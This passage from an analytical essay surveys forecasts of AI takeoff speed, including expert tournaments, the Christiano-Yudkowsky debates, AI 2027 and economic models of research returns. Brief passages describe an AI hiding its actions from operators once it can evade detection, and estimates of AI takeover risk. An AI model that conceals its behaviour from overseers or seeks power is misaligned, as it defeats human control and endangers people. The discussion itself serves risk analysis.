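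This pattern predates LEAP. In 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with what happened on three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% chance and domain experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Olympiad by July 2025, and domain experts 8.6%.

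Todd chose which forecasts to score, and he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so his list may make sceptics look worse than a neutral selection would. Other groups came closer. In another survey, analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, respondents were about right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath but too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Some forecasters expected too much. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then quickly becomes superintelligent. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the people behind it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%.

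### Later waves

LEAP has since covered several more AI milestones. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports forecasts of when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting, from the fifth wave, published in February 2026. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, from April and May.

| Milestone | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
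|---|---|---|
| AI beats the superforecaster score on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 |
| AI does software tasks that take an expert eight hours, with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |
| Most LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |

Superforecasters gave the earlier date each time, whereas they were the more sceptical group in the METR pilot. Among people who took part in both the first and eighth waves, superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts did.

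Some of these forecasts soon looked as poor as the one on programming. In the eighth wave, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have an 80% chance of completing tasks that take people 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. Specialists had the same problem. In February, a METR researcher wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that software forecasts from 14 January already felt "much too conservative".

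The ForecastBench milestone probably also came early. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI had matched superforecasters by July 2026. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human score dates from a single exercise in 2024, so improving AI systems are compared with a fixed score. That objection is fair, but Alexander reports that AI systems now also match or beat top people in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, so the evidence for parity doesn't come from ForecastBench alone.

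The AGI forecast allows a better comparison between safety leaders and other experts than the AI Impacts surveys did. The median expert's date was 2050, 17 years after the summit attendees' 2033, and the two groups were surveyed only about two months apart. LEAP's definition covers only non-physical work, which should make its date earlier. But AI has to outperform strong professionals in every such occupation, and a majority of the panel has to agree that it does, which should make the date later. The median expert also gave only an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, so someone with the typical expert's answers would reach even odds overall in about 2057. Safety leaders very probably expect AGI sooner, though the definitions make the size of the gap uncertain.

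Neither date is a forecast of takeoff speed. LEAP came closer with an early question about slow, moderate and rapid progress, which asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best description of events. FRI first presented the 23% for "rapid progress" as the chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, pointed out that the two differ, since someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. FRI corrected its report, as the comments on *Introducing LEAP* record, but maintained that the main findings stood.

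The two most recent waves concern AI's consequences. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and the decline of democracy, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers benefits such as longer lives.

### Benchmark errors and forecasts of acceleration

A forecaster who underestimated AI's benchmark scores should expect AI to match human researchers sooner, but needn't change the forecast of what happens next. A superforecaster in the METR pilot who gave an 8% chance of acceleration, and 18% if AI excelled at month-long research, should move towards 18% as that achievement comes closer. Going much higher would require a reason to think the conditional forecast was wrong too. LiveCodeBench Pro gives little reason to think so, since participants had said in advance that they would learn little from even a superhuman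 score on day-long research tasks.

The same mistake could still lie behind both forecasts. Todd gives two reasons for underestimating progress. The first is not fully allowing for how benchmark scores grow. When a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster could make this error and still be right about how fast the underlying AI was improving. The second reason is more relevant here. After AI progress sped up in 2024, Todd expected it to slow partway back to the old trend and gave too little weight to further acceleration. A sceptic with the same habit might underestimate the feedback loop as well. Faster progress also matters for METR's event, which uses 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. If progress has been faster since then, part of a threefold increase could come before AI automates any research.

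In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that simply extended the current trend. This counts against people who expected AI progress to slow down, but it doesn't favour those who expect an explosion, which would also break from the trend. FRI also found no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risks, so the experts who forecast AI benchmarks better haven't shown that they are right about takeoff.

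Forecasters have also erred in the opposite direction, overestimating AI's practical usefulness. FRI's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares predictions with a randomised trial of whether language models help people carry out laboratory tasks in biology. The median forecast was that the models would improve performance by 27%, but the actual improvement was 5%. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far. Much of AI research is programming, where panels have repeatedly underestimated AI. But like laboratory work, it also depends on long experiments and on judging what to try next, which benchmarks measure much less well.

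## Safety researchers' own forecasts of takeoff speed, 2008 to 2026

Surveys of AI safety researchers rarely cover takeoff speed, but several researchers have argued about it in public. Their exchanges and published models include the reasons for their forecasts, and often show when someone changed a forecast. Safety researchers have never shared a common view on takeoff speed. Some of the best known have expected AI to go from useful to unstoppable within days, and others over years.

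### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI in a long series of blog posts. Yudkowsky expected a sudden and local takeoff, in which one project builds an AI system that can improve its own design and soon leaves the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected something more like the agricultural or industrial revolution, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He thought many people would invent and improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each would help with the next, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway.

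Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about where ability comes from. Yudkowsky thought general intelligence might need only a few deep insights, so whoever found the last one could see an enormous jump in ability. Hanson thought it would take many modest improvements, none of them decisive. They also disagreed about whether a leader could stay ahead. Hanson thought projects would copy, buy and trade each other's advances, so no single project would get far ahead. Yudkowsky replied that an AI system that can redesign itself has little need for anyone else's advances.

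A takeoff can be fast without being confined to one project. If three companies a few months apart all automated their research in the same year, Yudkowsky would have been right about speed and Hanson about the number of actors. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that events had favoured his side even more than he had expected. That is a fair claim about the role of insights, since most language models use one neural network design, the transformer. It is less convincing about a single project pulling ahead, because several companies now compete at the frontier.

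### Christiano's case for a slow takeoff

By 2018 the main dispute was among people who all took an intelligence explosion seriously. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued for a slow takeoff from two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody will build slightly worse AGI before anyone builds AGI. The second is that slightly worse AGI would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. If both are true, incredibly powerful AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed. Christiano expected the gap between the two to last years, not months or decades.

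Christiano called an intelligence explosion very likely in the same essay. The disagreement was about how much would happen before it.

Christiano defined slow takeoff in terms of world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At the usual growth rate of about 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

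The forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* works out how fast a "slow" takeoff could be. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for people, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table compares this with tenfold annual growth in AI output. Human output stays at 100 throughout.

| Year | AI output, tripling | World output | AI output, growing tenfold | World output |
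|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | 0.001 | 100 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 1.3 | 101 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 12.5 | 113 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 125 | 225 |

In both cases, world output first doubles within a year between years 4 and 5. If AI output triples each year, world output has almost doubled over the previous four years, and a little growth in what people produce would complete that doubling, so this barely counts as a slow takeoff. If AI output grows tenfold each year, world output has grown by only an eighth over the same four years, so takeoff is fast. But even in the slow case, AI output goes from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years.

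For this reason some people dislike the word "slow". Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such a takeoff to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but dangerous to ski down. Tom Davidson, who also helped run the interviews about a 900-fold increase in research labour, estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

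Grace published *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018) on the day Christiano's essay appeared, and complained in it that years of argument had changed few minds. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, collected the arguments for a sudden jump and measured such jumps by how many years of earlier progress they equalled. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that none of the arguments justifies thinking a large jump more likely for AGI than for other technologies, where such jumps are very rare. But it treats the question as open because many thinkers disagree.

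### Yudkowsky's objections in 2021

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay passage by passage in an online chat, and then the two argued about it (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Yudkowsky mostly accepted the first premise but thought it proved little. He argued that people can nearly always find a precursor afterwards, but that the precursor need not have had much effect on the world or have come years earlier. His example was that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost could, and it was no use for generating power.

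Yudkowsky rejects the second premise, arguing that a precursor with 95% of the technology may have far less than 95% of the impact. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, but they have had far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the planet. Similarly, no one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had nearly all the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions.

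Thresholds in the outside world could also turn a small gain in an AI system's ability into a sudden change in its behaviour. For example, a system that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to behave, because they would catch it if it didn't, but that reason disappears once it can hide everything.

Christiano had already answered the chimpanzee example in 2018. He argued that chimpanzees are bad at science and at building an economy because evolution never selected them for either. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should get useful systems well before human-level ones. Yudkowsky agreed that the two processes differ, but thought Christiano found the difference too reassuring. He argued that evolution got from something like a chimpanzee to a human by adding relatively few genes, so at least one small change in design can make a mind vastly more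 general, and AI developers might find another by accident.

The example shows that such a jump is possible, but not that developers will reach it before they have built many useful, less general systems. Christiano's prediction on that point has held up rather well. Yudkowsky asked what kind of AI could have a large economic effect for years without being able to build a much better AI. Companies have earned tens of billions of dollars from language models while people still directed most of the research behind them, although the models have not come close to doubling world output.

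Their disagreement about self-improvement bears most directly on the feedback loop. Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied by comparing self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, and if each produces 1.001, it grows without limit. After 10,000 rounds, the first reaction has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while the second has grown to about 22,000 times its original size. Yudkowsky argued that the difference between mediocre and great self-improvement could be similarly small, and guessed that AI might go from one to the other in a month, or possibly an hour.

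The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't determine how long the number stays near 1. If AI's ability to improve itself rises slowly, AI could speed up research by increasing amounts for years without runaway growth, but if that ability rises quickly, this period might last only weeks. Christiano and Yudkowsky could agree about the threshold and still disagree completely about how much warning people will get.

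Yudkowsky also rejected world output as a measure of takeoff speed. He expected it to keep growing at about 5% a year until a superintelligent AI killed everyone, with no four-year doubling or years of 3,000% growth beforehand. He thought laws and bureaucracies would stop weaker AI from changing the economy much. For example, scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI system that did it in an hour would save almost no time, since nearly all the delay comes after the design. His forecast is hard to test in advance because steady growth is also consistent with the view that nothing dramatic is coming.

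### The forecast behind *AI 2027*

Both sides in 2021 argued mainly from analogies. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, tried to quantify each stage of a takeoff. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a separate calculation that accompanied the group's April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, assumes that AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027. It estimates what would follow from better software alone, with no increase in the computing power for training.

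For each stage, they estimated how long human researchers would need to reach the next one without AI's help. They then estimated how many times faster AI would make software progress.

| Milestone | What the AI system can do | Speed-up of software progress | Time to next milestone, humans alone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best coder's work on AI research, faster and cheaply | 5× | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
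| Superhuman AI researcher | The best AI researcher's whole job, faster and cheaply | 25× | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than any human | 250× | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than any human | 2,000× | – | April 2028 |

Four years of human work would take about four months at 5 to 25 times the normal speed. In all, the forecast fits about 118 years of human research into 13 months. The first speed-up is the most cautious, because Kokotajlo and Lifland thought superhuman coders would write code about 100 times as fast as people but speed up research only fivefold. Experiments would still take time to run, and somebody would still have to choose and interpret them.

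The median dates look far more exact than the forecast is. The 80% range for the time people would need to complete the last step, from superintelligent researcher to general superintelligence, runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. Four forecasters from another group, FutureSearch, also estimated the length of the first step, and their combined median was 0.55 years, almost twice the forecast's 0.3 years.

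The scenario was only partly based on these figures. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the team did the takeoff calculation fairly late, when changing the speed of the story would have meant a lot of rewriting. The calculation influenced how they spaced the milestones, but otherwise they mainly used it to explain views they already held. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 before publication, though he still thought 2027, the year in the title, was the single most likely year.

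### Criticism and a slower model

Second Thoughts' critique *When Decades Become Days* works out what the final stage would require. It points out that researchers could get a 2,500-fold speed-up (10 × 5 × 2 × 25) by choosing experiments ten times better, learning five times as much from each, avoiding bugs that would have wasted half of them, and using 25 times less computing power per experiment. Any one of these gains would be a remarkable achievement. The breakdown doesn't prove that such a speed-up is impossible, but it shows how much AI would have to achieve with a fixed supply of chips for the forecast to come true.

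Lifland credits Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal with pointing out real problems in the model that produced the starting date. He changed the model in response, but rejected titotal's wider argument that this kind of exercise has little value.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the original model and lists several of its faults. The old model for forecasting dates treated each gain in software efficiency as no harder to find than the last. It also overrated AI systems that were still well short of superhuman coding, partly because of a bug, and left out the computing power that experiments need. The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had. Most of that change came from fixing the model rather than from new evidence about AI, which is a good reason to treat any single version with caution.

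Takeoff is also slower in the new model. The model focuses on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results, because writing code faster helps less and less once experiments have to wait for chips. In the original forecast, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, but in the new model's median case each takes 1.2 times as long if research taste is the only thing improving. The speed of takeoff depends heavily on this ratio, much as it depends on the returns to research effort in the economic models.

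If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, any number of doublings would fit within 20 months, until the AI reached some physical limit. At a ratio of 1.2, the tenth doubling alone would take more than two and a half years. The new model doesn't establish which ratio is right. Doublings get faster over time in 38% of its simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in *AI 2027*. The model also includes a continuing supply of new chips, so progress towards superintelligence can continue even when the software loop alone would slow down.

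After the team's corrections in January 2026, Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate a leading company's coding by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within one year of that automation and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. Kokotajlo wasn't very confident in the model's forecasts of dates, and trusted its forecasts of takeoff speed even less.

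Lifland later gave AXRP a median estimate of two years from automated coding to superintelligence, with a one-in-five chance of ten years or more. Lifland's median date was 2032 for automated coding and 2035 for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. The median gap between the two was only about 15 months, because a few very late possibilities widen the difference between the median dates.

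### From later dates to earlier ones

During 2026 the group's forecasts moved back towards the original scenario. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress stayed at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff it describes would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In April *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that, on METR's measure, the length of the tasks AI can do seemed to be doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Impressed by a new Anthropic model, Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold for an automated coder from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year.

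Nobody knows where that bar should be. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) called this a huge weakness of forecasts based on task length in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and wrote that it was unclear whether any finite length would be enough. They added forecasts based on AI revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Their forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

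The large change came on 10 November, just after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused most of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

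Every member of the team then forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Together, the forecasts imply a very short gap between automating AI research and automating most other office work.

They reached the new dates in several ways. Some simply extended a trend:

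- Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic gave late 2027.
- Extending what staff say about how much AI helps them gave mid-2028.

These trend lines leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late. But staff could be overestimating how much AI helps them, which would make the last date too early.

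The team also kept only those simulations from its existing model in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. In the median remaining simulation, a superhuman AI researcher arrived in February 2027. The date moved later when the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, because the speed-up grew less steeply in those simulations.

Filtering the simulations this way is reasonable if the model's structure is right and only some of its numbers were wrong. But the team had thought the result so unlikely that only a small, extreme share of the original simulations survived, and the model itself may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusions, and warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made errors. The agreement between their methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several rely on METR's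 estimate or on figures from the same company, Anthropic.

In December 2025 Kokotajlo expected little evidence about takeoff speed to appear over the following year, and thought arguments about how to model it would matter more. Less than a year later, one outside estimate led the whole team to change its forecasts. That estimate covers an early part of the loop, in which AI helps people do research faster. No one has yet measured how the doublings behave once AI does the research without people. Lifland told AXRP that the most important number for that stage is how quickly research taste improves as AI becomes more capable, and that it had hardly been studied publicly.

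Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. Later in November, Kokotajlo debated the researcher Ege Erdil on a podcast. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave about 20%, and his median for full automation was 2040. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that either probability is high enough to need a serious plan.

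### What Christiano said in November 2026

Christiano had been the best-known defender of slow takeoff for eight years. He now heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he spoke for himself in an interview on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "something like maybe a 1/3" if developers stay on their current course. He described the risk that AI takes over in that year as closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed.

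The mechanism Christiano gives is the feedback loop. His main short-term worry is that companies are increasingly automating AI development, which could rapidly increase both the quality and the quantity of the labour that goes into it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He said these concerns had been on his mind especially "over the last few weeks", and Mowshowitz presents the new predictions as a response to METR's report. The two most prominent forecasts of that month therefore rely on the same estimate and should not count as independent evidence.

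The mathematician Olle Häggström notes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that Christiano also stressed how uncertain the timing is. Christiano's one-in-three estimate still means he thinks superintelligence probably won't arrive within the year. Häggström was already shortening his own forecasts, and the interview led him to shorten them further.

### How much of the 2018 view is left

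Christiano already thought an intelligence explosion very likely in 2018, so his warning is consistent with that belief. Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano now describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described a decade ago. The tripling example shows how drastic the change could be even in a "slow" takeoff, a term that never meant AI would take decades to overtake people.

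But a superintelligence in late 2027 would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the 2018 view. World output would have had to grow by about 19% a year to double in the four years before then, and it has grown far more slowly. By 2023 defenders of slow takeoff were also predicting that general AI systems would earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. The AI Futures Project put the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion in late 2025, growing roughly fourfold a year. At that rate it would be around $340 billion by the end of 2027, about a thirtieth of $10 trillion.

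Takeoff could be slow by Christiano's formal definition even if AI went from human level to far beyond it in months. Superintelligence might need years to build factories and robots and to get permission to use them. World output could then double between 2028 and 2032, and double again within a single year after that. His definition measures economic growth, whereas most people who worry about losing control of AI care more about how fast its abilities grow.

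Christiano still expects the same mechanism, but in the scenario he gives a one-in-three chance, there is much less warning. He had expected very powerful AI to visibly transform the world for years before anything stronger arrived. In that scenario, which he now considers quite possible, the strongest early effects appear inside a few companies and have little time to spread to the wider economy.

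Yudkowsky's forecast hasn't proved more accurate either. He suggested that AI might go from mediocre to great at self-improvement in a month or an hour. If the estimates of Lifland and colleagues are right, AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, so the mediocre stage has lasted at least six months. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in late 2027, that stage would have lasted about a year and a half. That is much longer than Yudkowsky suggested, but at the short end of the forecast by Christiano, who expected the stage to last years.

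## The economic model behind fast-takeoff forecasts

The speed of takeoff in the AI Futures Project's models depends heavily on whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the last. The Jones model, a short formula named after the economist Charles Jones, shows when this happens. Economists first used it to describe how research makes whole economies more productive. Most numerical arguments for a software-driven intelligence explosion apply it to AI.

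### When progress accelerates

Let S be the quality of AI software, which these models usually treat as efficiency. When S doubles, a company gets the same performance from half the computing power. Let R be the amount of research effort. The growth rate of S, or the pace of software progress, is then

g = k · R^λ · S^(−β)

Here k is a constant that sets the overall scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much additional researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because many researchers repeat each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new advances get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers progress half as fast once the software is twice as good.

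While people do the research, companies have to keep hiring to hold the pace of progress steady. The pace holds when R^λ and S^β grow at the same rate, so software doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort. Researchers can therefore estimate r from historical data by dividing the number of times software efficiency doubled over some period by the number of times research effort doubled.

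Full automation makes R rise in proportion to S, since more efficient software lets the company run more automated researchers on the same chips. Putting S in place of R in the formula gives

g ∝ S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. If r is below 1, each improvement makes the next one take longer, even though AI does all the research.

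The table shows how much this matters when β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.71 times | The same | 1.23 times |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 6 months | 14 months |
| Tenth doubling | 8 days | 6 months | 3 years 3 months |
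| All ten doublings | 20 months | 5 years | 15 years |

At r = 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 21 months, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 because software will reach physical and computational limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 0.3 and β 0.2, r would still be 1.5, but ten doublings would take 45 months instead of 20.

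The initial jump in speed matters too, since a company that suddenly gains millions of researchers should progress faster at once. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that this jump is between twofold and 32-fold, with a median of eightfold. If software had been doubling every six months, then after an eightfold jump with r = 0.7, the first doubling would take about three weeks and the first ten would take 23 months in total, after which progress would be back at its old pace. So even a forecaster who is sure that progress will slow down after the jump could expect five years' worth of it in under two years.

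### Estimates of r

The formula already includes the first of the four frictions, diminishing returns, as β. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued from past data that λ is probably large enough to outweigh it, because software seemed to have improved faster than the research effort behind it had grown.

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, and compared it with estimates of how fast each field's software had become more efficient. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest.

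The estimates of r are very uncertain. For language models, the range that should contain r with 90% probability is 1.07 to 3.21. For the other two fields, the ranges are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily be below 1 in either field.

Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort. Language models use a design feature called residual connections that owes a lot to work in computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves that work out. Counting all computer vision papers would add too much, since most of them did nothing for language models. To measure output, Ho and Whitfill had only average rates of improvement, so they had to assume that progress was constant. Progress may not stay constant. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for its models' error in predicting text before later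 training. That error has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using OpenAI's staff and computing to measure research effort. After ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language model software grew about threefold. If computing counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, roughly their shares of spending, r is about 0.96. The evidence for an r above 1 therefore depends partly on measuring effort by counting papers. But OpenAI also benefits from academic research, where staff and computing probably grow more slowly, so including academia would lower the growth of inputs and raise r.

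Growth in computing power may have inflated all of these estimates. Some algorithms help large models much more than small ones, so part of their measured benefit comes from companies using them in larger training runs. Training runs would stay about the same size during a software-driven explosion, so that part of the benefit would be missing. Davidson (2026) illustrates the problem with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model in 2025, then trains another in 2026 with better algorithms and three times as much computing. The old algorithms would have needed ten times the 2025 computing to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. If the company had used the new algorithms with only the 2025 computing, the old ones would have needed 2.5 times as much to match the result. The year's progress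 shrinks from 1.7 doublings to 1.3, which lowers r by about a quarter, for example from 1.4 to just above 1.

Davidson thinks the actual bias is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. That may be true of the companies' unpublished internal figures. But the argument is weaker for the public estimates of r, which cover years of very rapid growth in computing power.

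Other omissions could make the true value of r higher. Most estimates cover only pre-training, leaving out gains from later training and better tools. They also treat a more capable AI system as equivalent to a larger number of researchers. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinite copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little impact on the world, and Chan and colleagues similarly say that mediocre researchers, however many, may be unable to replace one genius. If talent matters that much, better AI systems would increase research effort by more than the formula allows. However, "intelligence" may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r if the model should measure intelligence.

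### A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to work out how quickly progress could accelerate. Averaging over the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of S then makes progress 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about eight and a half doublings, progress is at ten times its starting speed.

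In the model, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time software improvements have recently taken to halve the computing power needed to train an AI of given ability. Adding up nine doublings, to be on the safe side, gives 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The calculation makes one cautious assumption, which is that progress starts at today's pace and doesn't jump when AI takes over the research. Most of its other assumptions favour a fast result. Chan and colleagues leave out limits on computing power and data, assume that AI does all the research, and keep r at 1.4 while software becomes several hundred times as efficient.

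The value of λ is also odd. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate each other's work. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r unchanged would delay the tenfold speed-up only from 17 months to about 23. A change in r would matter much more, because if r were below 1, progress would never become ten times as fast.

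### Chips for experiments

Computing power is the most disputed friction. A company with a fixed supply of chips has to divide them between running automated researchers and testing their ideas. Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for scarce experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits how much the other can contribute, so a shortage of experiments would hold back progress even if the company kept adding researchers.

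A shortage of chips might limit the acceleration without preventing it. In a rough research note, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a case in which σ is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress about 30-fold with the same chips, before diminishing returns slowed it down. At that pace, two and a half years' worth of progress would take a month. A forecaster could therefore accept that computing power is a bottleneck and still expect what most people would call an explosion. But if σ were 0.5, unlimited researchers could at most double the pace under the same formula. Davidson quotes Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, as saying it knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two inputs depend on each other.

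Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to produce one a few months later. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the companies responded to changing prices. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their research money on it.

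Whitfill and Wu analysed this in two ways. In their baseline version, companies buy raw computing power. Its price fell, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose. Buyers do that when they can substitute the cheaper input for the more expensive one. The estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2.58, well above 1.

In the alternative version, the relevant input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share on computing. Buyers do this when they can't replace the input whose price is rising. The estimate for σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

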